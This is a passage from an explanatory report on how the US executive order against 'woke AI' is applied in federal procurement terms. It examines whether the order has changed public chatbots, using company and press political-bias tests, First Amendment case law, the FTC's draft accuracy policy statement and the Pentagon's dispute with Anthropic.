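Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw "many improvements" in the clause but thought parts of it could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

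### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

Some departments have issued their own terms. The Energy Department issued its terms in an acquisition letter on 8 May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. Its clause is more demanding than GSA's final text. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause does not mention DEI as an example. The contractor has to test for systematic bias, recheck compliance every year and correct material bias at its own expense. Corrections may involve adjusting the model or only its configuration.

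If the contractor fails to fix a violation within a set period, the Energy Department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the company's performance evaluation. A poor evaluation can hurt the company's later bids, so it may matter more than losing one contract. The department has not applied the letter to its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to fit to research. It also gave Microsoft Office as an example of ordinary software that may be exempt, whereas GSA's clause expressly covers productivity tools with AI features.

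The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo to acquisition leaders from the contracting official John Tenaglia. He wrote that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, but he let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. Harper reported that one of the three templates helps the office that needs the AI choose which disclosures to request, another lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides contract language. Many of the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI probably fall outside the requirements because they involve national security systems.

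A vendor with several federal customers may thus have to make an effort to ensure accuracy under a GSA order, provide neutral default behavior for the Energy Department, and meet terms that vary from one military buyer to the next. How strictly officials will enforce these requirements is still unknown. Will's October reporting on the GSA clause mentions no agency ending a contract or turning away a vendor for violating the principles.

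## Whether the order has changed chatbots sold to the public (July 2025 to December 2026)

The order could influence public chatbots even if no agency ends a contract over it, because companies might change their models to keep federal business. So far the evidence of this is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed work on political bias since July 2025, but both companies began that work before Trump signed the order. When The Washington Post tested leading models in June 2026, most still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers.

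### From a federal contract to a public chatbot

People who expect the order to change public chatbots reason that AI companies want federal contracts, that a separate model for the government costs too much to maintain, and that companies will therefore change the model they sell to everyone.

Vendors probably value federal contracts more for future revenue than for current revenue. Sahota told NPR that "potentially hundreds of billions of dollars" in future contracts might be at stake, according to Michigan Public. The deals that Anthropic announced in 2025 were far smaller. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), listed a two-year defense agreement worth $200 million and an offer to supply Claude across the government for $1 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The defense agreement averaged $100 million a year, about 1.4% of Anthropic's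 revenue, which was then running at $7 billion a year. That figure leaves out sales through partners such as Palantir. But a company that charges agencies $1 presumably hopes to earn much more from them later, so it has a reason to avoid offending them.

The claim about cost is true of some changes but not others. The Verge's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, from November 2025, repeated Robertson's point about the cost of retraining and predicted that changes made for the government would "likely trickle down" to the public. Changing a system prompt is much cheaper than retraining. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that customers who build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values. Vought also mentioned tools that let an agency add instructions to a model's existing system prompt. An agency could use them to make its own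 chatbot present both sides of every policy question.

However, Anthropic found that system prompts can change Claude's answers substantially but not reliably, so a vendor might still have to retrain the shared model if officials kept objecting to its answers.

A vendor may also be able to satisfy the government with documents alone. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the OMB memo the federal government's "most significant regulation yet of AI" because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can affect how companies develop products. But the law firm pointed out that the memo does not bar agencies from buying any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

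Vendors could face more pressure than the minimum requirements suggest. Vought allowed agencies to use the disclosures when comparing bids, as long as they tell vendors in the solicitation. A company with an eligible model could lose a contract to a rival because of a poor score for political bias. GSA's final clause adds to the uncertainty by keeping the government's right to run its own tests. EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners had objected to such tests in an earlier draft because GSA had not defined what developers should measure. A vendor that can't predict the test may make its model more cautious about politics in general.

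### What the companies have published

On 15 July, eight days before Trump signed the order, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that it was developing new tests for political bias and had spent several months gathering feedback from users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. The company may have known that an order was coming, but the text of the order can't have prompted work that was already under way.

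OpenAI published the results on 9 October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Researchers wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal prompts moved the models further from neutrality than angry conservative ones.

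OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That number is low partly because people seldom ask ChatGPT about politics, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the political answers. The company did not mention the order. GPT-5 came out about two weeks after the order was signed, which left almost no time for the order to affect its training.

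Anthropic published its own test on 13 November. It used the paired-prompt method on six models, with 1,350 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 reached the same verdict on even-handedness as Claude 92% of the time, which reduces the concern that using Claude as the grader favored Anthropic. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

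The two highest-scoring models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were both on the market before the order, so their developers evidently had other reasons to make them balanced by this test's measure. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 and had reported tests of political bias since February 2025. Its latest update to Claude's public system prompt, which told the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, came after the order and is more plausibly a response to it. But Anthropic did not mention the order when it explained the update.

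The Fortune article *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Fortune later corrected the article, which had misdescribed when and why Anthropic began training Claude against political bias.

Political pressure probably influenced what the companies chose to publicize. Three weeks before the test came out, Amodei defended Anthropic against the charge that its models were uniquely biased, in a statement that also listed its federal deals. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute in Claude's favor but did not cite the order. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that tech companies had been adjusting their policies to satisfy Republican critics even before the order. The order was therefore one of several sources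 of pressure, and a company that wanted to please the administration had reason to act without it.

### What outside tests have found

The best-known press test is Schaul's (2026) *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* in The Washington Post. Schaul asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and covered subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both.

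OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* listed the left-only shares for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya from the right-wing social network Gab, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude presented both sides in the other 57% of its answers. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

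The word limit greatly affected the results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and then relaxed its conditions one at a time. The last step dropped questions that do not divide the main parties, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

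| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, with a 30-word limit | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some of the lean remained even under the last set of conditions, where 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of center overall, though most of those were moderate. For Claude, 15.8% were center-left and 81.1% endorsed neither side. These figures are higher than the ones in the table because a model can mention both sides and still favor one.

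The Decoder concluded that Trump's push for "anti-woke" AI had not changed chatbots' general political lean so far. The Post's results contradict the claim that the order has already made public chatbots neutral or conservative. But they can't show that the order had no effect, because Schaul did not put the same questions to earlier models under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 could lean left, but less than it would have without the order.

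Schaul also reached the models through the connection that software developers use, with a system prompt written for the test instead of the instructions that OpenAI or Anthropic gives its public app. If a company had responded to the order by rewriting those instructions, which is the easiest way to respond, this test would have missed the change.

Federal buying power does not easily explain the differences between companies. Google and OpenAI both want government customers, yet Google's model gave the most balanced answers in the test and OpenAI's gave the least. OpenAI's result was close to that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is unlikely to sell to US agencies. Six models are too few to be sure, but design choices within each company seem to matter more than whether it sells to the federal government.

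Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested more directly for change over time by giving political quizzes to seven chatbots. It found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had his own reasons for wanting it to be less "woke", so Grok's change is poor evidence that the order had an effect.

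Companies also have a commercial reason to make their chatbots politically balanced. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had asked 10,000 Americans to judge chatbot answers, and people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views. If a public chatbot becomes more balanced in 2027, its developer may be responding to customers rather than to the order.

A more convincing test would be to ask the public and government versions of each chatbot the same questions at regular intervals, and to include chatbots from developers without federal business. If federal vendors' public chatbots changed suddenly after new contract terms took effect, and the other developers' chatbots did not change in a similar way, that would be real evidence that federal buying had influenced the vendors' public products.

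### Free speech outside the contract

If the order did change public chatbots, it could raise a constitutional problem. The government may decide what it buys, but the First Amendment limits its power to use money to control what a recipient says elsewhere. The Supreme Court applied that limit in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International in 2013. Congress had offered private groups money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition for the American groups that had sued, because it made them profess the government's view as their own, even in work the government did not fund. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside it.

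An agency that requires neutral answers from the AI models its own employees use is specifying what it buys. Rejecting a suitable model because the same company's public chatbot had defended affirmative action would be much harder to justify.

The difficult case is a single model that serves both the government and the public. Critics can argue that a company can't develop such a model "in accordance with" the order's principles without also changing what the model tells the public, so the condition affects speech the government never bought. The government can reply that the company is free to offer agencies a separate version, and that using one model to save money is a business decision. The disclosure option also supports the government's position, since it may let a vendor comply without changing the model.

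The 2013 case also only partly matches the order, because it concerned grants and a required statement of belief, while the order sets terms for a product and doesn't ask vendors to say they agree with them. But the order names DEI as its example of a dogma, so a vendor could argue that the government is penalizing a particular viewpoint. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment can protect an independent contractor who loses government work in retaliation for speech.

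A vendor suing on this ground would need evidence that officials acted because of its public speech rather than a fault in the product they bought. The order's statement that it creates no enforceable rights would not block the suit, because the vendor would be relying on the Constitution.

### Other measures that reach further or work differently

Trump signed another AI order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued the OMB memo. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) targets state AI laws. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the department judges too burdensome. Trump complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results".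 Like the July order, this one instructs federal officials and puts no direct duty on chatbot companies.

It did lead to a proposal that could affect them. Section 7 told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to issue a policy statement by 11 March 2026 on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement also had to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft, which it published in July as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

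This proposal covers public chatbots. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) argued that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's answers to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The proposal rests on section 5 of the FTC Act, a statute that applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government. A company that advertised an objective chatbot but secretly trained it to favor one party would be an obvious target, while one that openly sold a conservative or progressive chatbot would have a better defense.

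Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law under the FTC's approach. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explained that the draft statement extends deception beyond false claims about a product to how a company designs its model. But a policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in a particular case.

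The proposal is also the clearest link between the July order and possible regulation of public chatbots. EFF, a digital rights group, says the draft "directly references" the order. It urged the FTC to withdraw the draft as an unconstitutional attempt to regulate lawful speech, and filed a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. The order's ideas may therefore still reach consumer products, but under a different law and through a different agency. The FTC's 2026 consumer-protection probe of AI companies also relies on the agency's existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on a federal contract.

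The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, has asked Congress to set national standards so that Americans benefit from AI "without politically biased outputs". A law like that could go further than the order and bind every chatbot company, but the government could no longer argue that it was just a customer choosing what to buy.

In 2026, Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The central disagreement was over Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of Claude in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over the July order. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei would not give way on these "red lines". They restrict what a customer may do with the model, while the order's principles concern what the model writes. Nextgov's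 *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), an opinion piece, tied the administration's case to the order because both relied on the claim that models such as Claude are politically biased. It also noted that Claude was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified systems. The OMB memo's requirements do not apply to national security systems.

The directive relied on the president's authority over federal agencies, and the designation relied on procurement powers that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers for security reasons. The designation could affect other defense contractors that use Claude in their military work. Neither measure prevented Anthropic from selling Claude to the public.

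The dispute showed vendors that they could lose federal business even without violating the order, which may make some of them more careful about offending the administration. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and accepted that risk, so the government's buying power does not always make a company change its product.
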